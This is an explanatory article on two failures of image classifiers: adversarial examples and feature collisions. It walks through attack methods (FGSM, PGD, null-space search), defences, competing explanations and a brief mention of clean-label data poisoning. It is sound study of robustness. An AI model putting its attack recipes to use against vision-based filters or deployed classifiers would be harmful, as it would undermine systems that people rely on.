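# Colliding images and adversarial examples: two opposite failures of image classifiers

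## What are the two failures, and how do they differ?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "the digit 7". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. They are accurate on ordinary pictures but have two opposite weaknesses. They can be too sensitive to some changes in a picture and not sensitive enough to others, and the same network can have both problems. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed so slightly that a viewer notices nothing, but the network's answer changes. Two pictures collide when they look quite different to a viewer but the network computes the same internal numbers for both, and so gives the same answer.

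Adversarial examples have the longer history. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists early cases from 1988 and from work on spam filters in 2004. It credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with naming them and showing that deep image networks are also vulnerable. Nobody has solved the problem since, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still judged networks far less robust than human vision in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026).

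The opposite weakness drew attention later. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued that networks are too insensitive to many changes that matter. A year later, in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, Li, Zhang and Malik described such insensitivity as "in some sense the opposite" of adversarial examples. They took the word "collision" from hashing, which gives each piece of data a short code. Two items collide when they have the same code.

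### Pixels, layers and scores

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a widely used test collection, are greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Colour takes three numbers per pixel, so a 32-by-32 thumbnail from the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072 numbers and a 224-by-224 photograph has 150,528. Image files commonly allow 256 levels for each number, so the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

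A norm combines all those differences into a single number that measures how far apart two images are. The l-infinity norm is the largest single difference. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Turning one pixel of a black 784-pixel image white gives a distance of 1 in both norms. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.05 gives an l-infinity distance of only 0.05 but an l2 distance of 1.4. Researchers usually set a norm bound, written ε (epsilon), as the largest change they allow. For CIFAR-10, the most common bound, which Salvatore and colleagues also use, is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which allows every number in the image to change by up to eight steps.

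A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces are the network's features at that layer. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) use the features at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer acts as a linear classifier on them. It outputs the logits, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest score.

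Since each layer depends only on the one before, two images with the same features at one layer have the same features at every later layer, and the same logits and label. Li and colleagues rely on this in their search for collisions, so they need to match the features at only one layer.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe the situation using pre-images. The pre-image of an image x is the set of all inputs that give the same result as x, where the result may be the features at some layer, the logits or the predicted class. The feature pre-image lies inside the logit pre-image, which lies inside the class pre-image. Any two pictures that a network labels "7" share a class pre-image, which is unremarkable. Sharing features is a much stricter condition, because every later layer then gives the same output for both pictures.

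The definitions need an oracle, which is whatever determines the true label of an image. In practice the oracle is a group of people. For example, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) counted an altered digit as having a new true label when more than 70% of the labellers agreed on that label. In the paper's formal set-up, the oracle can also put an image in a "garbage class", which keeps meaningless noise out of the definitions.

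### Three questions about a pair of images

Both failures can be described by comparing an original image x with a second image x′ in three ways: how far apart they are in pixel values, whether a person sees the same thing in both, and whether the network's outputs for them agree.

| Pair | Distance in pixels | Same thing to a person? | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based adversarial example | Small | Yes | No |
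| Invariance-based adversarial example | Small or large | No | Yes |
| Feature collision | Often large | Either | Yes, exactly or nearly |
| Harmless invariance, such as a shifted object | Often large | Yes | Yes |

For the formal versions, write D(x) for the predicted class and O(x) for the oracle's label, and start from an image that the network gets right. Tramèr and colleagues call x′ a sensitivity-based adversarial example if

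D(x′) ≠ D(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

on the assumption that no change within the bound alters the true label, so that O(x′) = O(x). They call x′ an invariance-based adversarial example if

D(x′) = D(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

provided that x′ still belongs to some recognisable class. In both cases one of the two labels changes and the other stays put, which is what makes the failures opposites. Pixel distance does not separate them.

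In the first definition, the bound ε replaces a human judge. If ε is small enough, nobody needs to check whether the true label has changed. But the bound is a crude substitute. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, at an l2 distance of 19 from the original, next to a copy of the original with random noise of the same l2 size. They also turn an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

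Jacobsen and colleagues, who introduced invariance-based examples, set no limit on distance. Their definition requires x and x′ to produce the same features at a layer, the same logits or the same predicted class, while the oracle gives them different labels. The loosest version, where only the predicted class has to match, is too broad. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, an attacker with an image of an 8 could simply pick any other digit that the classifier misreads as an 8. To catch more than ordinary test errors, a definition needs either a norm bound or a match at the features or logits. One demonstration by Jacobsen and colleagues meets the stricter matching requirement. In it, a competitive network gives exactly the same probabilities for 1,000 classes to a photograph and a series of images with quite different content.

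A feature collision occurs when two different images have the same features at some layer, and its definition doesn't involve an oracle. In practice the features are usually only nearly the same, since most searches stop at a close match.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) built a single procedure that can search for either failure. It starts from an image that strongly activates one output unit of a network, such as the unit for "cup". In adversarial mode, the search changes the unit's response as much as it can while keeping the pixels close to the starting image. In invariance mode, it moves the pixels away from the starting image while holding the response steady. They ran the search on 77 output units of a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, that had been trained against adversarial examples. The mean l2 distance from the starting image was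 72 for the adversarial images and 271 for the invariant ones. For scale, an all-black and an all-white image of that size are 388 apart.

Neither set fits its textbook definition exactly. A distance of 72 is large for an adversarial example, partly because this network was robust and partly because the search had to silence the unit, which is harder than changing the label. The invariant images still lowered the unit's response by about a third.

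### When a collision is an error

A useful classifier must ignore some differences between pictures. There are 256 to the power 784 possible images of MNIST size and only ten digits, so huge numbers of images must share a label, and often they should. For example, a 7 moved two pixels to the left is still a 7. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the shifted object as a case where ignoring evidence is desirable. Engstrom and colleagues note that convolutional layers, a standard component of image networks, came into use to make networks insensitive to shifts.

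A classifier is at fault when it ignores changes that alter the true label. Jacobsen and colleagues call such changes "semantic" and call changes that leave the true label the same "nuisance" changes. The distinction is exact in an artificial task called adversarial spheres, where each input is a point on one of two spheres of different radius and the label identifies the sphere. Rotating the point is a nuisance change and changing its radius is a semantic one, so a classifier can safely ignore everything except the radius.

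Photographs have no such formula, and a network may discard the wrong information. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". Texture predicts the class well in standard collections of photographs, and a network that relies on it becomes insensitive to shape, which people use to recognize objects. The term for harmful insensitivity is "excessive invariance".

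Li and colleagues raise a related objection to their own results. They found families of images with nearly identical features, but images in the same family often look alike to a person too, so a network's failure to separate them may be harmless. They reply that each image in a family also collides with a target image that a person can clearly tell apart from it, and the objection doesn't apply to that pair.

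"Feature collision" also has a narrower meaning in research on data poisoning, where an attacker plants doctored pictures in a training set. In that research, as in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the planted picture must be close to one image in pixels and close to a different image in features. The wider sense, used by Li and colleagues, requires only that the features match, whatever the pixels are. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) cautions that two images whose features nearly coincide in one network may have quite different features in another, so a collision in either sense is specific to a particular network.

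### Both failures in one small classifier

A classifier simple enough to check by hand can fail in both ways. Suppose it tells 3s from 8s in pictures of 784 pixels. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products; a positive total means "3" and a negative total means "8". It has 392 weights of +0.1 and 392 of −0.1. A dim picture of a 3, with all its pixel values between 0.05 and 0.5, gets a total of +2, so the classifier labels it correctly.

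Lowering every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05, and raising every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.05, reduces the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per pixel, or 3.92 over all 784 pixels. The score falls to −1.92 and the answer flips to "8", although no pixel has moved by more than 13 of the 255 steps. The smaller 8/255 bound from CIFAR-10 would also flip the answer, since it allows a drop of 2.46.

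Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, changing each pixel by ε can shift its score by ε × m × n. Their linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

The direction of each pixel's change matters. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.05, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, one twenty-eighth of the deliberate shift. To flip the answer, a random pattern would have to move the score by about fourteen times this typical amount, which does not happen in practice.

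With the same weights, some very large changes to the picture have no effect on the score. Raising every pixel by 0.5 adds 19.6 through the positive weights and subtracts 19.6 through the negative ones, so the score stays at +2. This moves the picture by 14 in l2 distance, ten times as far as the adversarial change. The score stays the same whenever the weighted sum of the change is zero. That is one condition on 784 numbers, so the picture can move in 783 independent directions without changing the score. These directions span the null space of the weights.

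A brightened 3 is still a 3, so that collision is harmless. But suppose lighting up 20 more pixels, all by the same amount, closes the loops of the 3 and makes it an 8. If ten of those pixels have positive weights and ten have negative ones, the score stays at +2 and the classifier still outputs "3", which makes the picture an invariance-based adversarial example.

In this classifier, one pattern of small changes works against every picture, and the free directions are the same for every picture. In a deep network, both depend on the picture because there are nonlinear functions between its many layers. These functions also add collisions. The common ReLU function, for example, turns every negative number into zero. The arithmetic also leaves out human perception. Only human labellers can determine whether a person would overlook a change of 0.05, or at which added pixel the 3 becomes an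 8.

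## How can a change nobody sees flip the prediction?

In the small classifier for 3s and 8s, each pixel had one weight, so an attacker only had to change the pixel's value in the direction opposite to the weight's sign. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so an attacker first has to find out whether to raise or lower each value.

### From a slow search to a single step

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r, in l2 distance, that would make a network give an image x + r a chosen wrong label while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the wrong label. The loss measures how badly the network's output fits a given label, and training reduces it. The search succeeded for every image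 they tried, in every network. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a whole set of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065 per pixel value, which is less than two steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

Any explanation must account for two results. First, random noise does far less harm than a deliberate change. A network still classified 51% of digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Second, attacks transfer, meaning that images made to fool one network often fool another. Digits altered to fool one small network also fooled an even smaller one 20% of the time, while random noise of somewhat greater size never did.

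Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with one step, the "fast gradient sign method". It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is a list with one number per pixel showing how quickly the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The attack keeps only the signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. Every pixel's value changes by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a two-class linear classifier, this is the same attack as the one on the 3s and 8s, and no other change within the bound raises the loss more. For a deep network, it only approximates the most harmful change, because the gradient changes as the image does. It still works well. With ε at 0.25, which leaves MNIST digits visibly altered but readable, one deep network mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence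 of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether PGD finds anything close to the worst change allowed. For each of five images, they started it from 100,000 random points within the bound. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses. From their experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, though they left open the possibility of rare points with much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

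### Training on attacked images

The same search can serve as a defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker picks the change δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, the trainer picks weights that keep that loss low. In practice, the trainer does this through adversarial training, which means running PGD on each batch of training images and then updating the weights on the attacked versions, with their correct labels. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no attack within the bound could succeed, but PGD only estimates the maximum loss, so a low loss on its attacks doesn't guarantee this.

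Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried training on images altered by their one-step attack, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% and 90% in two variants, because such noise mostly cancels out. With PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on attacked MNIST digits and 46% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but they needed much larger networks than accuracy on ordinary images requires. Later networks have done better on attacked images.

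### Many small changes that add up

Adversarial training reduces the problem but doesn't explain it. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation: deep networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes add up as they do in the classifier for 3s and 8s. Szegedy and colleagues had offered a more complicated one, in which adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling would almost never hit. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the attack direction and found wrong answers over a long unbroken stretch, which showed that an attack depends on the direction of the change rather than on reaching an exact point.

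Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, they should make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network's agreement with a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, was 54.3%. The researchers also tested whether the mistakes came from quirks of individual networks, which averaging should remove. An average of twelve networks still got 91.1% of attacked digits wrong.

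*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) supports part of this account with a theorem about convolutional networks with random weights, before any training. It proves that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step reverses the network's two-way decision. For a typical image of d numbers, the step's length is about 1/√d of the image's length, times a constant that depends on the network. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, 1/√d is 1/388. The proof shows that the output is moderate in size, that the gradient is not small, and that the gradient hardly changes nearby. A small step along the gradient is therefore enough to change the output's sign.

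A network with random weights has learned nothing, so patterns in the data cannot explain its adversarial examples. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and a smooth nonlinear function, which rules out the standard ReLU. It also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between trained networks. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so whatever trained networks share must come from their training.

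### Fragile patterns that predict the label

That shared element could come from the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the class. A classifier trained only for accuracy will tend to use these patterns because they improve its accuracy. An attacker can then change the prediction by altering the faint patterns and leaving the visible ones alone.

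They called such patterns "non-robust features". A feature here is any function f that turns an image x into one number, whether or not a network computes it. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning f tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

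Their main experiment trained a network on labels that look wrong:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a cat, and pick a target class, say "dog".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "dog". To a person it is still a cat.
3. File it under "dog", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on untouched images with correct labels.

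With randomly chosen targets, the new network scored 63.3% on the real test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a second version, the target followed a fixed rule, so that every cat image had "dog" as its target, and the score was 43.7%. The second result is more informative because the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, so a network that had learned from it would have scored close to zero. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

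The idea also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs would pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly informative pattern should help with other kinds of learning, not only with predicting labels. They built one set of CIFAR-10 images from the patterns an ordinary network uses (non-robust) and another from those an adversarially trained network uses (robust). They trained networks on each set with labels and in three ways that need none: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then measured a simple classifier's accuracy on the resulting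 features, as a fraction of its accuracy after the same training on normal images. In the worst case, this fraction was 0.791 for the robust patterns and only 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between kinds of training.

Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This narrows but does not overturn the claim of Ilyas and colleagues, who defined usefulness as agreement with the label. The mislabelled images do teach a network to predict labels correctly, but the new result shows that non-robust features carry little other information about the picture.

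Ilyas and colleagues had also reported that ordinary training on images with only the robust patterns yields a fairly robust network, which suggested that the weakness lay in the data. Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment too, with a more damaging result. At the usual bound of 8/255, such a network kept 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Cleaning the data was not enough, because the new network again came to rely on fragile patterns.

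### Interference between concepts that share directions

Neither explanation so far describes what happens inside the network. A recent line of work starts from a shortage of space. ResNet-18, a common classifier, has to tell 1,000 classes apart using 512 features at its second-to-last layer. A network can manage this by giving each concept a direction in the space of features and letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. (Papers on the subject call the concepts "features".) Overlap has a cost. If aᵢ is the strength of concept i in an image and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, the network's reading for concept j is

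aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other concepts i.

When concepts overlap, each one that is present adds a little to the readings for the others, and the sum of these additions is called interference. It stays small on natural images because they contain few concepts at a time, but an attacker can raise many at once. If concept j overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, raising each of those by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading for j, as much as if j were fully present. Small changes to many pixels add up in the same way, but here the layout of the concepts determines which changes affect the reading.

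In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in toy networks trained to reconstruct 100 inputs after compressing them into 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition through sparsity, the share of inputs that are zero, because networks pack in more concepts when few are active together. Vulnerability to adversarial attack rose with superposition, apart from a dip where networks stored concepts in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition at a given sparsity.

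In a real network, ResNet18, they could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition there. They compared versions with more and less adversarial training, and measured how well a second network, a sparse autoencoder, could rebuild each version's features from a few active concepts. It did better on the robust versions, which they read as a sign of less superposition. This measure is indirect, because features that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild.

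Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They designed a task in which the true label is the class with the most total evidence in the input, so they could recompute the label after every attack. They varied the number of dimensions available. With one dimension per class, all 1,000 attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes PGD found pointed almost exactly in the direction expected from the overlaps (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction).

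They also varied which inputs tended to occur together. When inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their concepts differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When inputs were strongly correlated, every network arranged its concepts in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. In these experiments, attacks transferred because the correlations in the data led the networks to share an arrangement.

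The results for image classifiers were more mixed. The team put a narrow layer just before the final scores and checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap at the final layer explains little about those attacks. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, so the effect does not require an artificial bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but do not claim that it is necessary.

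In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. The same kind of toy network received 30 strong inputs and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak inputs at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. The result fits the idea that robust networks have less superposition because they represent less, but the experiment's design largely guarantees it. The attack's size was 10% of the average input length, or about 0.9 or more, while a weak input never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could overwhelm any weak input.

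### Two kinds of adversarial example

Different explanations may apply to different adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues themselves allowed for other causes, and in 2019 Preetum Nakkiran showed how to make adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs" and set out to count them.

The test uses four more copies of the attacked network, each trained from a different random start. An attack that rewrites patterns in the data should also change the copies' outputs, while one that exploits a blind spot of a single network should not. The score is the shift in the copies' average output between the original and the attacked image, divided by the typical shift between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack shifts the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, and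 a score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network.

The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift a little.

| Norm bound | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
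| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs account for most of the weakest attacks and disappear at the usual limit on the size of the change. They are also easily undone by the small random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, which restored the correct label for 86% of images made specifically not to fool other models. Ordinary attacked images kept the wrong label 95% of the time. Sharpness-aware training removed many bugs, but an attacker could still alter the patterns in the data with a change no larger than before. With adversarial training, the attacker needed a change about four times as large.

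The score uses transfer as a proxy for use of the data, but the work of Stevinson and colleagues gives a reason for caution. Networks with the same layout of concepts share attacks because of their interference, so an attack can transfer without rewriting a predictive pattern. Crawford and colleagues partly answered this concern by repeating the mislabelling experiment with attacks made not to transfer. The new networks scored only 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. Attacks that don't transfer therefore seem to carry no useful patterns, but it is less certain that all attacks that do transfer carry them.

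### What the explanations imply about images that differ greatly

All this work concerns small changes, and most of it implies little about pairs of images that look quite different but get the same answer. The near-linear account comes closest to predicting such shared labels. A linear score keeps growing as an image moves away from the training data, so a network should be confident even about images that show nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained on digits. It assigned more than 50% probability to a digit for 98% of them, and it classified nearly half of those as a 5. But these images share only a label, and the fact that small effects add up gives no reason to expect them to share features.

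The account based on fragile patterns can explain some collisions. To build one of their data sets, Ilyas and colleagues started from one image and adjusted it until its features at the second-to-last layer approximately matched those of an unrelated image. With an ordinary network, the result still tended to look like the starting image, which makes sense if the network relies heavily on faint patterns. But the account doesn't explain which visible changes a network will ignore.

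Superposition implies collisions because the network represents more concepts than it has hidden units. In the toy network of Gorton and Lewis, 20 hidden units receive weighted sums of 100 inputs, so the input can change in at least 80 independent directions without affecting the hidden units. Most such changes would activate many concepts together, which natural data rarely do, and neither superposition team looked for them. Adversarial bugs are sharp dips in the loss close to one image and have no evident connection to distant images. Only Salvatore and colleagues start from the distant images. They attribute adversarial examples to classes that include far too many of these images.

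## How can very different images get identical features?

ResNet-50 takes in 150,528 numbers and puts out 1,000 logits. Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem implies that any continuous function from more numbers to fewer must give at least two inputs the same output. Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues use this theorem in *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (2026) to show that collisions must exist in such classifiers. But the theorem holds inside any region of image space, however small, so the two inputs might be almost the same picture. Finding out whether very different pictures collide requires examining the layers more closely.

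If two images have identical features at one layer, they also have identical features at every later layer, because each layer depends only on the one before. Two images with different features at one layer can still get identical features at the next. Some networks have shortcut connections that carry features past a layer, and in those networks the features must match on every path for the collision to persist.

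### Negative sums that ReLU sets to zero

A layer's pre-activations are the weighted sums it computes before applying the activation function. ReLU turns negative pre-activations into zero, so an image with pre-activations (3, −1) and another with (3, −50) both have the features (3, 0).

Li and colleagues worked out which inputs collide in this way. Take a target image whose pre-activation at unit i is tᵢ, and let the unit have weights wᵢ and a constant term bᵢ. Another input x has the same features as the target exactly when

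wᵢ · x + bᵢ = tᵢ for every unit with tᵢ > 0, and

wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every other unit.

A picture with two pixels, p and q, can show the effect. Suppose a layer computes p + q, p − q − 1 and q − p − 1, then replaces negative sums with 0. If both pixels are 0.5, the sums are (1, −1, −1) and the features are (1, 0, 0). Another picture has the same features if p + q = 1 and the two pixels differ by no more than 1. These pictures form a line segment, with white beside black at one end, black beside white at the other, and every mixture of the two in between.

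Each equality generally removes one dimension from the set of colliding inputs, and each inequality can cut off part of what remains. The proposition covers a layer with d inputs and N₊ units that are positive for the target. If N₊ < d, the colliding inputs form a convex polytope in a space of at least d − N₊ dimensions. A convex polytope is a flat-sided shape without dents, and this one may extend without limit in some directions. Because it has no dents, any weighted average of colliding inputs also collides.

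Li and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose first hidden layer turns 784 pixels into 256 features. Even if all 256 units were positive, the set of colliding inputs would still have 784 − 256 = 528 dimensions. Every unit that ReLU sets to zero can add another dimension.

### What a search for the corners found

To find corners of the polytope, Li and colleagues picked one unit i that is not positive for the target and searched for an image u that minimises

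α · L₊(u) + β · L₋(u),

where α and β set the balance between two terms. With sⱼ(u) for the pre-activation of unit j on image u, the terms are

L₊(u) = ½ Σ (sⱼ(u) − tⱼ)², summed over the units that are positive for the target, and

L₋(u) = sᵢ(u) + Σ |sⱼ(u)|, summed over the remaining units other than i.

The first term holds the positive units at the target's values. The second makes unit i as negative as possible while keeping the others near zero, and each choice of i leads towards a different corner. A simpler search that only matches features has nothing left to optimize once it is inside the polytope. Li and colleagues suspect that this is why such searches, including those that produce model metamers, tend to stop near the edge.

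They found five corners for each polytope and drew 2,000 random mixtures of these corners. In every experiment, the network assigned all 2,000 mixtures to the target's class. The last column of the table gives the average distance between corners as a share of the average distance between two images in the data set.

| Network and search | Confidence on target | Confidence on mixtures | Distance between corners |
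|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, starting from the target, a 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13% |
| MNIST, starting from another image | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13% |
| VGG-16, starting from another photograph | 0.993 | 0.995 | 13% |
| VGG-16, patches, church matched to itself | 0.952 | 0.877 | 23% |
| VGG-16, patches, church matched to a cleaver | 0.999 | 0.800 | 26% |

Across all the ordinary searches on VGG-16, a standard network for photographs, the corners were 12 to 24% as far apart as two photographs from the collection. These results are better evidence than those for MNIST. In the digit network, the search worked on the first layer, so the polytope consists of images and its mixtures must collide. In VGG-16, the search worked on a layer near the end called fc6, where the polytope consists of features from the previous layer. Mixing the pixels of two images does not mix their features in the same proportions, so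 nothing guaranteed that the mixtures would keep the target's label.

The images at the corners of one polytope often looked alike, since people are poor at noticing fine-grained differences. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second search that built images only from 32-by-32 patches of real photographs, drawn from a store of 37 million. This forced coarser changes, which are easier to see, but the features matched less closely. Confidence fell from 0.999 for the cleaver to 0.800 for the mixtures, whereas identical features would have given identical confidence.

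In the reviews published by the conference NeurIPS (2019), one peer reviewer doubted that the images were different enough, objecting that the corners still looked similar or had clear artifacts and that traces of the target were visible even in the patch version. The objection is weaker when a corner is compared with its target. Li and colleagues report that the images in the second digit experiment were plainly not 7s, yet the network classified them as 7s with certainty. But the judgement that they did not look like 7s rests on pictures in the paper, not on labels from a panel of people.

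Li and colleagues also argue that these polytopes come from the architecture, so training on more data can change their size but in general cannot remove them. This holds for layers that shrink their input or widen it only a little. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to avoid all collisions. At least n units must be active to determine an input x of n numbers, and a different set of at least n units must be active for the opposite input −x. A layer that pairs every weight vector with its negative reaches this minimum, because one unit of each pair keeps the value that the other loses.

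A layer with twice as many outputs as inputs can still have collisions. In very large layers with random weights, collisions are almost certain if there are at most 3.3 times as many outputs as inputs, and almost certainly absent if there are at least 10.5 times as many. Whether a wide layer has collisions therefore depends on the weights it learns in training.

### Changes that the weights cancel

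Weights can also cancel a change before it reaches the activation function, as they did in the classifier for 3s and 8s. Ozbulak and colleagues apply the same idea to the first layer of real networks. If W is the layer's weight matrix and φ is a vector in its null space, so that Wφ = 0, then for any number β

W(x + βφ) = Wx + βWφ = Wx.

The features stay the same whatever activation function follows, so replacing ReLU does not prevent this. The nullity, or size of the null space, is the number of inputs minus the rank of W, which is the number of linearly independent outputs. The rank cannot exceed the number of outputs, so the nullity is at least inputs minus outputs. The "null-space search" method computes the null vectors of the first layer with standard linear algebra, without optimisation, and adds a multiple of one or more to the image.

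They list the nullity of the first layer for 19 networks, and subtraction reproduces most of the entries. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the first layer turns into 192.

| Network | Numbers per patch | Outputs per patch | Inputs minus outputs | Reported nullity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |
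| AlexNet | 363 | 64 | 299 | 299 |
| ResNet-50 | 147 | 64 | 83 | 84 |
| DenseNet-121 | 147 | 64 | 83 | 85 |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 768 | 0 | 13 |
| ViT-Large | 768 | 1,024 | below 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 27 | 64 | below 0 | 0 |

Where the reported figure is higher than the difference, some outputs are combinations of others. ResNet-50 has one such output. The 13 for ViT-Base is less certain, because *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports only 2 for a ViT-Base with the same patch size. The two teams may have used different trained weights or different cut-offs for what counts as zero. They agree on 576 for the tiny model and 0 for ViT-Large.

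The nullity of 84 that Ozbulak and colleagues report for MobileNet-V3 looks wrong. The standard version of that network starts with patches of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers, so its nullity cannot exceed 27. With 16 outputs, it should be 11, which is the figure they give for Lite R-ASPP, a network built on MobileNet-V3.

The nullities of all layers in ResNet-50 add up to 40,701, but that total overstates what an attacker can use. A null vector is sufficient by itself only in the first layer. At a later layer, some image must produce the altered features, and finding that image means solving a nonlinear equation.

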